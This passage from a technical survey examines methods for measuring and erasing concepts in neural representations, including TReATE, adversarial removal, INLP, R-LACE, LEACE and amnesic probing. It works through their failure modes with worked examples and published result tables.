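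The minus sign applies only to the encoder, because the treated-concept head must still be trained to reduce its own error. Gradient reversal trains both in one step. In ordinary training, an error signal travels back from the head through the encoder, and every weight moves to reduce the error. A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the head passes activations forward unchanged but multiplies the returning signal by −λ. The head's weights still move to reduce the error, while the encoder's weights move to increase it.

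### The estimator

After this stage, Feder and colleagues train one classifier on the original representation φ and another on the altered representation φ′. They call the difference between the two TReATE, the textual representation-based average treatment effect:

TReATE = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖ z(f(φ(xᵢ))) − z(f′(φ′(xᵢ))) ‖₁

Here f and f′ are the two classifiers, z is the list of class probabilities, and N is the number of test examples. The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences over all classes. If a review's probabilities change from 0.9 positive and 0.1 negative to 0.6 and 0.4, it contributes 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

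Because the differences are absolute, the result can show that adjectives affect the classifier's predictions, but not whether they make those predictions more positive or more negative.

### Tests with known effects

Feder and colleagues compared TReATE with true effects measured on edited texts. For adjectives, they deleted every adjective from product and film reviews and recorded how a sentiment classifier's output changed. For gender and race, they built 33,738 sentences from 42 templates and had a classifier label each sentence by mood. In "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym", changing the gender means replacing "Sara" with "Dan" and "she" with "he". Changing the race means replacing "Sara" with a name more common among African Americans.

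Each dataset had three versions, in which the correlation between the treated concept and the class label was negligible, moderate or strong. For adjectives, the correlations were 0.06, 0.40 and 0.76. For gender and race, the correlation was only about 0.24 in the strong version.

The table includes two baselines. One is the conditional difference between texts with and without the concept, which Goyal and colleagues also used. The other, iterative null-space projection, repeatedly trains a linear classifier to detect the concept and removes the direction the classifier uses, without protecting any control concept.

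| Concept | Correlation with label | True effect | TReATE | Conditional difference | Null-space projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | negligible | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.010 | – |
| Adjectives | moderate | 0.376 | 0.351 | 0.094 | – |
| Adjectives | strong | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 | – |
| Gender | negligible | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.020 | 0.313 |
| Gender | moderate | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.331 |
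| Gender | strong | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
| Race | negligible | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.080 | 0.591 |
| Race | moderate | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.621 |
| Race | strong | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.190 | 0.650 |

TReATE is never more than 0.039 from the true effect, and it clearly identifies the one version in which race has a large effect. It is less reliable for small effects. When the correlation is negligible, its estimate of the effect of race is more than three times the true value.

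The baselines look worse than they are. The true effects in the table are averages of absolute changes, but the conditional difference averages the outputs first, so opposite changes cancel. Deleting "lovely" from one review may lower the probability of "positive" by 0.3, while deleting "terrible" from another raises it by 0.3. The average absolute change, summed over both classes, is 0.6, but the difference between the average outputs before and after is 0. The causal concept effect, as Goyal and colleagues define it, would also be 0. The gap between 0.397 and 0.010 for adjectives may therefore come mostly from the difference in averaging.

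Null-space projection greatly overestimates every effect it was tested on. Feder and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the lack of control concepts, but that can hardly be the whole explanation. The control for race is gender, and the true effect of gender with negligible correlation is only 0.086. Removing gender along with race could not plausibly raise an estimate from 0.014 to 0.591. The projection was also tested with a different classifier, a logistic regression on a single summary vector, whereas the other classifiers also received the vectors of all the words. Two classifiers that differ this much will disagree on many sentences even if neither uses race.

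### When the treated and control concepts are correlated

Control concepts are meant to handle correlation, but a strong correlation makes the goals of the loss incompatible. In the running example, the concept and the confounder agree in 90% of inputs, so a classifier can predict the concept with 90% accuracy from a representation that keeps the confounder.

Conversely, if a representation contained no information about the concept, no classifier could recover the confounder from it with more than 60% accuracy. A classifier using it would predict "present" equally often for inputs with and without the concept, but the confounder is present in 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. The error rates in the two groups would therefore add up to at least 80%, an average of at least 40%.

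Training ends in a compromise that depends on λ and on how easy each concept is to predict. Balancing the training examples first, so that the concept and the confounder are independent, would remove the conflict. This requires no labels beyond those the two heads already use, but it discards data.

The published experiments barely test for this problem. The names in the mood sentences give little reason to expect gender and race to be correlated, so the encoder can lose one and keep the other. Feder and colleagues also report no effect estimates without control concepts, so their results don't show how much the controls contribute.

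Feder and colleagues compare one control with two, using topics that a statistical model found in the reviews. The treated concept was the topic most typical of films. The true effect is unknown because deleting a topic from a review would leave the text unreadable. As expected, the estimate was always higher for film reviews than for reviews of kitchen appliances. Adding a second control changed the estimate from 0.207 to 0.190 with negligible correlation, from 0.260 to 0.247 with moderate correlation, and from 0.605 to 0.607 with strong correlation. They interpret the decreases as confounding that the second control removed, but the changes are small and the last is an increase.

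### The original classifier or a new one

The causal concept effect compares two inputs to the same classifier, whereas TReATE compares two classifiers, f and f′, on the same input. The formulas in *CausaLM* use one letter for both classifiers, but its description of the experiments shows that each representation gets its own newly trained classifier. This is hard to avoid because the forgetting stage changes all 12 layers of BERT, so the weights of the original classifier may no longer fit the new activations.

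A new classifier can make up for a missing concept by using something correlated with it. In the running example, let the class label be identical to the concept, and let the original classifier read the concept perfectly and ignore the confounder. Switching the concept changes its output from (1, 0) to (0, 1), an effect of 2. Now suppose that the altered representation keeps the confounder but no other trace of the concept. The new classifier predicts the label from the confounder, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. It differs from the original by 0.2 on the 90% of inputs where concept and confounder agree, and by 1.8 on the rest, so

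TReATE = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.36

The estimate is less than a fifth of the true effect. If the representation had lost the confounder too, the new classifier could only assign each class a probability of 0.5, and TReATE would be 1. Protecting the control makes the estimate worse here because the new classifier can use the control in place of the concept.

Even the value of 1 is only half the true effect, because removing a concept is a smaller change than switching it. Take sentences that are identical except for gender, and let a and b be the original classifier's probabilities of "joy" for the female and male versions. A share p of these sentences has the female version. If both classifiers give accurate probabilities, the new one, which cannot read the gender, outputs the average pa + (1 − p)b. Its average distance from the original classifier is then

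p · (1 − p)|a − b| + (1 − p) · p|a − b| = 2p(1 − p)|a − b|

This is at most half of |a − b|, the effect of switching the gender.

For gender, however, TReATE was 15–45% above the true effect. Something besides the loss of gender must have contributed, such as differences in what the two classifiers learned about the rest of the sentence. Feder and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator measures the effect of removing a concept, while their gender and race tests measure the effect of switching it, and they count the close agreement as an empirical success. The calculation suggests that the agreement is partly coincidental, because an underestimate from removal offsets an overestimate from retraining.

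A suitable control would be a third classifier, built on a version of BERT that was trained on the same texts without removing any concept. Feder and colleagues define this comparison but omit it from their results tables. Subtracting the comparison's value from TReATE would show roughly how much of the difference comes from retraining alone.

TReATE is therefore better suited to a developer deciding whether to build a classifier without the concept than to an auditor who wants to know what a deployed classifier uses. Feder and colleagues provide some direct support for the developer's use. They trained classifiers on data with the strong correlation and tested them on data with the negligible one. Forgetting gender raised accuracy from 92.4% to 97.1%, and forgetting the treated topic raised it from 58.4% to 74.2%.

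### Information that survives the adversary

The method also requires the concept to be gone from the altered representation. The accuracy of the treated-concept head should then fall to chance, but chance accuracy is not reliable evidence that the concept is gone, as Elazar and Goldberg showed in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018). They trained networks on Twitter messages to predict either sentiment or whether a message mentioned another user, while an adversary with gradient reversal tried to predict the author's race, gender or age. The race labels were estimates based on dialect and location.

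The adversary's accuracy stayed around 50% (chance level). Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier, which they call the attacker, to predict the same attribute from the finished representation. The table shows the attacker's accuracy.

| Main task | Attribute | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
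| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

In the first row, the adversary was 49.0% accurate and the attacker was 56.0% accurate on the same messages, although both had the same architecture and training data. With about 10,000 test messages, 56.0% is 12 standard errors above chance. For gender and age, adversarial training removed only about a fifth of the attacker's advantage over chance.

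An adversary can fail in this way because the encoder keeps changing while the adversary learns. For example, a representation might consist of one number, +1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent. The adversary learns to answer "present" for positive numbers. If the encoder then reverses the sign, the adversary is wrong every time, which the loss rewards more than making the adversary uncertain. The adversary adapts, the encoder reverses the sign again, and the adversary's accuracy averages about 50%, even though any classifier trained on a frozen version would detect the concept without error. Real representations have many more dimensions, so the changes can be subtler than a reversed sign.

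Elazar and Goldberg also ruled out the possibility that the encoder had hidden the attribute only in the messages it was trained on, because attackers recovered it from those messages too. The attackers consistently classified the attribute correctly for some messages, and words typical of those messages were rarer than other words. Rare words receive few updates during training, so the encoder may never unlearn what they reveal.

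In the experiment with sentiment and race, using five adversaries at once reduced the attacker's accuracy slightly, from 56.0% to 54.8%, but a larger adversary did not help. Raising λ to 5 left the sentiment classifier no better than guessing, and with ten adversaries a main task could not be trained at all. When 80% of the messages in each sentiment class came from one racial group, the attacker still reached 58.6% accuracy against five adversaries.

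### Checking with a fresh probe

The attacker is a simple check that works for any adversarially trained representation, including those in *CausaLM*:

1. Finish the adversarial training and freeze the encoder.
2. Choose labelled examples in which the treated concept is independent of the controls and of the class label.
3. Train a new classifier, the probe, to predict the treated concept from the frozen representation, with at least as much capacity as the adversary had.
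4. Measure its accuracy on examples that neither the encoder nor the probe has seen, and compare it with chance and with a probe on the original representation.
5. Repeat the procedure for each control concept, where accuracy should stay high.

The second step matters because a probe can otherwise succeed by predicting the control or the label. Elazar and Goldberg balanced the attacker's data for this reason, even when the encoder's training data were unbalanced. The fourth step matters because a test on old data would have understated the problem. The attacker's accuracy for race was 56.0% on old messages and 59.7% on new ones.

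Feder and colleagues ran probes of this kind. On the original representations, the probes predicted the treated concepts with high accuracy, in some cases almost 100%. On the altered representations, accuracy was only slightly above chance for gender and adjectives and somewhat higher for race and topics, so the training had removed much of the information about these concepts but not all of it. Accuracy for the control concepts also fell slightly, by 2–10 percentage points.

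A successful probe proves that information about the concept remains, but a failed probe doesn't prove that it is gone, because a classifier with a different architecture or more data might still recover it. Feder and colleagues note this limit and recommend their probes only as a sanity check for cases where the true effect is unknown. Probes also can't detect damage to unlabelled concepts, and such damage would change the new classifier's output and inflate TReATE.

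### Other uses of "adversarial"

The term also appears in work on TCAV unrelated to removing concepts. *Adversarial TCAV* (2020) adds adversarial perturbations to the concept images and the random images, records their activations, and fits the CAV to those activations. Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, describes the resulting adversarial CAV, or A-CAV, as an attempt to make concept vectors more effective and robust.

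*GCAV* (2025) describes an attack that altered the example images for "dotted" so that their activations in one layer of GoogLeNet resembled those for "striped". The TCAV score of "dotted" for zebras rose from 0.52 to 0.96, although the classifier had not changed. Training on perturbed images may protect a CAV against such manipulation, but it does not remove a correlation in the concept examples. For example, if most of the striped things are pictured outdoors, the perturbed images will still show them outdoors.

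Adversarial debiasing, which uses a second network to make a classifier fairer, is more closely related. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a bottleneck that recognises 200 activities, such as frying or pedalling, in photographs of people. A language model proposes the concepts, and CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions, scores how well each concept fits a photograph. A single layer of weights then predicts the activity from these scores.

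The bottleneck alone reduced bias only slightly. Tong and colleagues measure bias amplification, which is how much more the predicted activities reveal about a person's gender than the true activities would at the same accuracy. It was 8.19% for the bottleneck and 8.68% for a network without one, even though most of the concepts were unrelated to gender. They therefore kept only the strongest concepts for each photograph and trained the final layer against an adversary that tried to predict gender from the model's output. They report that the combination reduced bias by 28% with very little loss of accuracy.

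This adversary acts on the predictions, whereas the one in *CausaLM* acts on the representation on which a classifier is later trained. Since CLIP supplies the concept scores, debiasing the final layer changes the concepts' weights but not their scores. If CLIP scores "kitchen" higher when a woman is in the picture, it still does after debiasing, and the explanation is as confounded as before.

Tong and colleagues also ran into a version of the retraining problem. When they removed the concepts most closely associated with gender and retrained the final layer, the model recovered the information about gender from other concepts. They had to remove the concepts at test time instead, by setting them to zero without changing the model's weights.

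## Linear erasure and the limits of removing a concept

Adversarial training changes the encoder, but the concept may still survive in the representation. Linear erasure leaves the network unchanged and transforms the activations of one layer so that no linear classifier can predict the concept from them. Because this goal covers only linear classifiers, it is possible to prove that a method has achieved it.

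In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) call activations linearly guarded if no linear classifier predicts the concept from them better than always guessing the concept's most common value. They also want the transformation that removes the concept to change everything else as little as possible.

### Iterative null-space projection

Their method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the concept and then deletes the direction it used. If ŵ is the classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1, each round replaces the activations x with

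Px = (I − ŵŵᵀ) x

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, then subtracts from each activation vector its component along ŵ, the classifier's unit weight vector. The classifier now gives every input the same output, but a new classifier can often still predict the concept using another direction. INLP therefore repeats the two steps until a newly trained classifier does no better than guessing.

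In the running example, where the activation s carries the concept and t the confounder, the weight vector of a least-squares classifier tilts 18 degrees from the s axis towards t. Deleting that direction leaves a single number per input, from which a linear classifier can still predict the concept with 81% accuracy. The second round deletes this number too, leaving nothing of either activation.

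In real representations, a nonlinear classifier can still recover a concept after linear erasure. Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from GloVe vectors, which represent each word by a list of numbers learned from the words around it. A linear classifier at first separated male-biased from female-biased words perfectly. After 35 rounds of erasure its accuracy fell to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. They therefore recommend feeding the erased activations only to a linear classifier, such as the last layer of a network.

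For a deep classifier, they freeze the encoder, erase the concept from its output and retrain the last layer. They tested this on 393,423 short biographies, using a classifier that predicted which of 28 professions each person had. With BERT representations, 300 rounds of erasing gender reduced the average gap between men and women in the share of correctly recognised professionals from 0.184 to 0.095, but also reduced accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2%. Each round trained the gender classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession, which resembles the within-class sampling that Delzer and Bender recommend for CAVs.

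### A game between predictor and projection

INLP deletes the direction that best predicts the concept, but deleting a different direction may do more damage to prediction. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, search for the most damaging one directly. They set up a game in which a linear predictor θ tries to reduce its error and a projection P tries to increase it:

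min over θ, max over P:  Σₙ loss(yₙ, g(θᵀPxₙ))

Here yₙ is the concept label of example n, and g turns the linear score into a prediction. P removes at most k directions, and the user picks the smallest k that works. This is adversarial training in which the encoder is restricted to one projection.

For linear regression the game has an exact solution. If the rows of X are the activations, with their mean subtracted, and y contains the concept labels, the best projection is

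P = I − (Xᵀy yᵀX) / (yᵀXXᵀy)

The deleted direction, Xᵀy, consists of the covariance of each activation with the concept, and is the signal direction from the work on Pattern-CAVs. INLP would instead delete the regression weights, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, which are the weight vector from that work. In the running example, the signal direction is (1, 0.8), and deleting it leaves only multiples of t − 0.8s, which is uncorrelated with the concept, so one round is enough.

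Classification has no such formula, and the set of projections is awkward to search because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE, the relaxed version of the game, also allows these averages, which are the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum. Training alternates between improving the predictor and improving P, and moves P back to the nearest allowed matrix after each update to P.

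The following results are for BERT representations of the biographies. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time.

| Erasure | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% |

The comparison also included BERT models trained adversarially with gradient reversal. The adversaries' accuracy fell almost to chance during training, but new classifiers recovered gender more than 99% of the time. This was a worse failure than Elazar and Goldberg had found.

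R-LACE still protects only against linear classifiers. After it erased gender from the GloVe vectors, nonlinear classifiers could predict gender with over 90% accuracy. Erasure can also add a concept to every example instead of removing it. When Ravfogel and colleagues used R-LACE to erase "glasses" from the raw pixels of celebrity photographs, it drew something like sunglasses on every face, so a linear classifier could no longer tell who had worn glasses.

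Removing a single direction can also replace INLP without solving a game. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that its Mean Projection, which removes the difference between the group averages, prevents linear classifiers from recovering gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changes the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less. INLP scored better on a test of stereotyped word associations, but most of its effects appeared after gender was no longer linearly recoverable, so the extra rounds were probably not removing subtler traces of gender.

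### The closed-form solution

Least-squares concept erasure, the method of *LEACE* (2023), needs neither rounds nor a game. It starts from an exact condition. A linear transformation P guards a concept if and only if the transformed activations have zero covariance with it:

P · Cov(x, c) = 0

This fixes which direction P must send to zero but not where the rest of the activations should land. An orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest place on one particular line or plane, and another choice may move the points less on average. LEACE makes the choice with the smallest mean squared change:

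r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) Π Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) rescales the activations to be uncorrelated and have equal variance. Π keeps only the part along the rescaled Cov(x, c), and Σ^(1/2) undoes the rescaling.

For a yes/no concept, write k for Cov(x, c) and β = Σ⁻¹k for the least-squares weights. The formula then becomes

r(x) = x − k · βᵀ(x − μ) / βᵀk

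LEACE uses the weight vector β to estimate how much of the concept an input contains and subtracts that amount along the signal direction k. In the running example, its mean squared change is 1.96, compared with 2.03 for the orthogonal projection.

LEACE guarantees that no linear predictor can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess under a convex loss, such as squared error or logistic loss. This guarantee does not extend to accuracy or ranking. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative under AUROC when the group averages are equal. In the running example, t − 0.8s has the same average with and without the concept, but if the noise is normally distributed, checking whether it is above zero still identifies the concept 56% of the time.

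A later variant, SPLINCE, erases the covariance between the activations and the concept but also keeps the covariance between the activations and the task label.

### Amnesic probing

Erasure becomes a method of explanation when someone compares a model before and after it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, object that a probe can show what information a representation contains but not whether the model uses it. Their alternative has three steps:

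1. Take a trained model and measure how well it performs its task.
2. Erase a concept from its activations.
3. Measure the performance again, and treat a drop as evidence that the model used the concept.

They applied this to BERT to test, for instance, whether predicting a missing word depends on part-of-speech information. A probe's accuracy on a property was not correlated with the property's importance for the task. Rane and colleagues' lens experiment is consistent with this finding.

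The third step is sound only if the erasure removes the concept and nothing else. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that both erasure and adversarial training fail this requirement, even under very favourable conditions.

### Why a probe uses more than the concept

A probe will obviously use a correlated feature if this makes it more accurate. Kumar and colleagues prove that it can do so even when it gains no accuracy. Their Lemma 3.1 makes three main assumptions:

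- The activations consist of two separate parts. The concept part, z_p, changes when the concept changes, and the task part, z_m, contains the features for the classifier's main task.
- The concept part alone separates inputs with and without the concept perfectly.
- For the inputs closest to the boundary of a probe that uses only z_p, the task part also separates the concept.

A maximum-margin probe is a linear classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example. By the lemma, under these assumptions and with activations centred on zero, such a probe always gives some weight to the task part.

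The proof starts from the clean probe w · z_p and turns its weight vector slightly towards the task part, without changing its length:

α (w · z_p) + ‖w‖ √(1 − α²) (e · z_m)

Here e is a unit vector that separates the nearest inputs. With α = 0.99, the first term loses only 1% of its size, while the factor √(1 − α²) in the second is about 0.14. As α approaches 1, the loss shrinks much faster than the gain, so a small enough turn moves the boundary away from all the nearest inputs. Inputs farther away may come closer to the boundary, but if the turn is small enough, they stay farther from it than the nearest inputs originally were.

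### How projection makes a fair classifier unfair

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the consequences with two activations, one for profession and one for gender. The same thing happens with six invented people, whose values in the order (profession, gender) are

```
( 1,  1)   ( 1,  3)   ( 1, −3)
(−1, −1)   (−1, −3)   (−1,  3)
```

The sign of each number gives the person's label. A fair profession classifier uses only the first number and gets all six people right. A clean gender probe would use only the second number, with a margin of 1. Profession and gender agree for the people nearest to the probe's boundary, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so weighting both numbers equally raises the margin to √2 (about 1.41), which is the maximum.

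INLP deletes the direction of this slanted probe. The first number then becomes half the difference between profession and gender:

| Profession and gender before | Profession value after |
|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 3 | −1 |
| 1, −3 | 2 |

The three people in the table have the same profession, and the classifier gave the same output for all of them before the erasure. The classifier hasn't changed, but it now classifies one of them incorrectly and one correctly, and its output for the third favors neither class. The results for the other three people mirror these. The output depends on gender only because of the attempt to remove it. An analyst using amnesic probing would see the drop in accuracy and wrongly conclude that the classifier had relied on gender before the erasure.

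Their Theorem 3.2 generalises the example. If the probe uses both parts, the first projection mixes them, and no later projection can undo this, because a projection discards information. In the less likely case that the probe uses only the task part, the first projection damages the task features and leaves the concept untouched. Each further round that finds a new direction in which the activation vectors vary shortens them, so enough rounds can reduce them to zero.

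### A slanted direction in adversarial training

The paper's Theorem 3.3 applies the same idea to adversarial training. A linear layer reduces the two parts of the activations to one number, ζ. The main classifier predicts the profession from ζ, and the adversary predicts the gender from it. Ideally, ζ would depend only on profession.

Suppose four people have the (profession, gender) values (1, 1), (3, −1), (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). If ζ is the profession value, the main classifier is always right with a margin of 1, and an adversary that predicts gender from the sign of ζ is right half the time. Now let ζ be the sum of the two values divided by √2, which is 1.41 for the first two people and −1.41 for the others. The signs are the same, so both accuracies are unchanged, but the main classifier's margin rises from 1 to 1.41. Maximizing the margin therefore favors a representation that contains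 gender, and the difference does not show in the adversary's accuracy.

The adversary's loss, unlike its accuracy, might still penalise the slanted version. The second half of the theorem shows that the slanted version also has a better combined loss under two further assumptions: the profession and gender labels agree for the people nearest to the main classifier's boundary, and those people's gender features are sufficiently informative about profession. The correct representation is then not a stable end point of training.

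### Experiments with a classifier that never used the concept

Kumar and colleagues then dropped the simplifying assumptions and tested both methods on text:

| Data | Main task | Concept to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sentences | Does the sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the message mention another user? | Author's gender |
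| Twitter-AAE | Is the message positive or negative? | Author's race |

The experiments varied how often the task label and the concept label agreed, from 50% (no correlation) upwards. In the test of INLP, the main classifier was trained only on examples with the same value of the concept, so it could not have learned to use the concept. A good removal method should therefore leave the classifier unchanged.

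On the synthetic data, INLP eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to 50%, which is chance level, at every correlation, and accuracy fell faster when the correlation was higher. At every correlation above zero, accuracy fell to chance on MultiNLI and ended below 60% on the two Twitter datasets. The classifier stayed frozen throughout these tests, so its failure does not prove that a retrained one would find no usable information. Freezing is appropriate for amnesic probing, though, because the aim is to learn about the existing classifier.

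Stopping INLP as soon as accuracy starts to drop can leave the model more sensitive to sentence length than it was before the erasure. On synthetic data with 80% agreement, changing only the sentence length at that point shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

Nobody can edit the author's gender out of a real message so easily. For such cases Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score, which uses the minority examples, those whose task and concept labels break the usual pattern:

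ψ(f) = |1 − Acc(f) / Acc(clean)|

Both accuracies are for the minority examples, and the clean classifier is one trained on a single value of the concept. If the tested classifier gets 60% of these examples right and the clean one 80%, the score is 0.25. On the synthetic data, the score correlated at 0.83 with the effect of editing the concept directly. But it cannot distinguish reliance on a concept from general damage. A classifier that guesses at random would score 0.375 here, even though it does not use the concept.

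Adversarial training reduced the score on MultiNLI compared with ordinary training, but left it well above zero. On the Twitter data it made no significant difference. On the synthetic data, the score was zero after ordinary training but positive after adversarial training. When Kumar and colleagues started adversarial training from a clean MultiNLI classifier, its score began to rise after six rounds.

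On MultiNLI, the concept probe's accuracy stopped falling at a higher level when the correlation was stronger. The task features alone could produce this result, so a fresh probe needs balanced examples.

### Whether newer erasers escape

The theorems rely on maximum-margin probes, and the size of the error depends on this choice. For the six people above, the maximum-margin probe tilts 45 degrees towards profession, whereas the difference between the two genders' averages tilts only 8 degrees. Deleting the direction of that difference would leave all six professions recognisable. But experiments with ordinary training losses showed the same failures, and logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin solution on separable data if training continues long enough.

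Repeated projection causes the collapse to zero, but several methods avoid that collapse. R-LACE and LEACE remove a single direction for a yes/no concept, which explains why R-LACE barely affected the profession classifier. *Shielded Representations* (2023) also projects repeatedly, but it uses the gradients of a nonlinear probe, which does not reduce the number of dimensions. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) replaces each projection with a gradient update that makes the concept harder to recover. These last two methods still depend on a trained probe, and Kumar and colleagues conjecture that any such method will run into similar problems.

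LEACE trains no probe and has an exact guarantee, so it is the method most likely to avoid the problem. To test this, the table shows the output of the running example's classifier, h = t, after each kind of erasure. This classifier ignores the concept and predicts the confounder from the sign of t. INLP uses least-squares probes, and SPLINCE treats the confounder as the task label, which leaves only one possible transformation.

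| Erasure | Output of h | Change in output when c alone goes from −1 to +1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | t | 0 | 98% |
| INLP, one round | 0.90t − 0.30s | −0.59 | 91% |
| INLP, two rounds | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| R-LACE | 0.61t − 0.49s | −0.98 | 66% |
| LEACE | 0.79t − 0.63s | −1.27 | 66% |
| SPLINCE | 2.78t − 2.22s | −4.44 | 66% |

LEACE also makes the classifier's output depend on a concept that did not affect it before, because it subtracts a multiple of s from t to cancel their shared correlation with the concept. SPLINCE has the largest effect because it has to scale up what remains after erasure in order to preserve the covariance with the confounder.

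This may be acceptable for fairness. After LEACE, the output has the same average in both groups, as the method guarantees. Kumar and colleagues apply a different standard, under which changing a person's gender should not change their result. An explanation of the original classifier has to meet their standard, because the causal concept effect is defined by such changes.

### What a changed prediction shows

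For a linear classifier h and a yes/no concept, the formula for LEACE shows exactly what amnesic probing measures. The output after erasure is

h(x) − Cov(h, c) · βᵀ(x − μ) / βᵀk

The output therefore changes if and only if it is correlated with the concept, meaning that its average differs between inputs with and without the concept. The test thus detects the plain conditional difference that the causal concept effect was meant to replace. For example, the classifier h = t has a covariance of 0.8 with the concept and loses 32 percentage points of accuracy, although the concept's effect on it is 0.

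A classifier can respond to a concept even if erasing the concept leaves its predictions unchanged. For example, the classifier h = t − 0.8s responds to the concept directly, and switching the concept changes its output by −1.6. But the influence through s cancels the correlation through t, so the output has zero covariance with the concept and LEACE leaves every output unchanged.

Deleting the same number of random directions is a natural control for the general damage that erasure does. This control would not reveal the false alarm for h = t, because a random direction is rarely closely related to the concept or its correlates. The overestimates from null-space projection in Feder and colleagues' experiments may partly have the same cause as this false alarm.

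If the confounder has been recorded, stratifying by it gives a concept direction along s alone. Deleting s leaves h = t intact and changes h = t − 0.8s, which is correct in both cases. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* imposes a similar condition within each class of the task, which would have the same effect when the class is the confounder. However, the original guarantee no longer holds, because a linear classifier can still predict the concept from t with 88% accuracy after s is deleted. Keeping the correlate therefore conflicts with hiding the concept, as it does in adversarial training with control concepts.

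## Estimating effects from generated and matched counterfactuals

Because erasure works on the representation, it cannot both hide a concept and keep the concept's correlates. Changing the concept in the input avoids this tradeoff. For example, an edit can remove the cars from a photograph and keep the bicycles, and the original classifier can process both versions without retraining. However, the edited input is hard to obtain. Some methods generate it, some look for a similar real example, and others train a second model to predict how the classifier would respond to it.

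### Image pairs from an autoencoder

Goyal and colleagues generate the inputs with a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE) trained on the classifier's training images. The encoder compresses an image into a list of numbers, the latent code z, and the decoder turns z back into an image. Both also receive the class label L and the concept label C, so z only has to store what the labels don't specify, such as the position and width of a coloured bar.

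The decoder-only estimate needs no real image:

1. Draw a random code z and choose a class label L.
2. Decode z twice with the same label, once with C = 1 and once with C = 0.
3. Run the classifier on both images and subtract the second output from the first.
4. Average the differences over many codes.

The encoder-decoder estimate starts from a real image. The encoder infers the image's code, and the decoder turns that code into an image with the opposite concept value. The estimate is the difference between the classifier's outputs on the real and generated images. It can explain a single prediction or a chosen set, such as all the misclassified images. One classifier was trained on photographs in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. Its probability of "woman" for one photograph dropped from 0.88 to 0.40 when the VAE removed the glasses. For another photograph and a classifier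 trained with a 60/40 split, removing the glasses lowered the probability only from 0.94 to 0.92.

Both estimates hold the class label and the latent code fixed, but anything else the decoder has learned to generate along with the concept may change.

The encoder-decoder version's estimate also includes reconstruction error, because it compares a real image with a generated one and the classifier may respond to blur in the generated image. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) describes a similar encoder and generator but compares the counterfactual with a reconstruction of the original, so both images have passed through the generator.

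### A known effect and a null effect

Nobody can verify from the data alone that a VAE separates one concept from all the others, so Goyal and colleagues propose two diagnostic tests. The first treats the class label as the concept. If the classifier is reasonably accurate, changing the class should have a large effect, so a small estimate suggests that the generator draws the classes poorly. The second adds a dummy concept to each image with probability 0.5, independently of everything else, and its effect should be zero.

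The tests used coloured handwritten digits. Each effect is the absolute change in probability averaged over the ten classes, so a complete switch from one digit to another scores 2/10 = 0.2. The label's effect was 0.152 and the dummy's was 0.003.

Failing either test is strong evidence against the estimates, but passing both does not show that they are correct. The null test is especially easy to pass because the dummy is unrelated to anything in the images, so the generator has no correlation to copy. A harder test would use a concept that is correlated with other image content but that the classifier is known to ignore.

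### Coloured bars and pasted objects

Goyal and colleagues controlled how the images in three datasets were generated, so they could change the concept directly and measure its true effect. In the first dataset, the classifier distinguished horizontal from vertical bars, and the concept was colour. When both colours were equally common in each class, TCAV correctly gave colour no importance. With the 90/10 split from the first section, colour still had no effect on the classifier's predictions, but the TCAV score was 1.0.

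In the second dataset, the classifier distinguishes bathrooms from showers, and the concept is an object cut out of another photograph and always pasted at the same size and place. Classifiers ignored the object when the scenes were easy to tell apart, so Goyal and colleagues chose two that are easy to confuse. The second column of the table gives the share of each class that had the concept (a red bar or a pasted object).

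| Data | Share with concept | True effect | Decoder only | Encoder-decoder | Conditional difference | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
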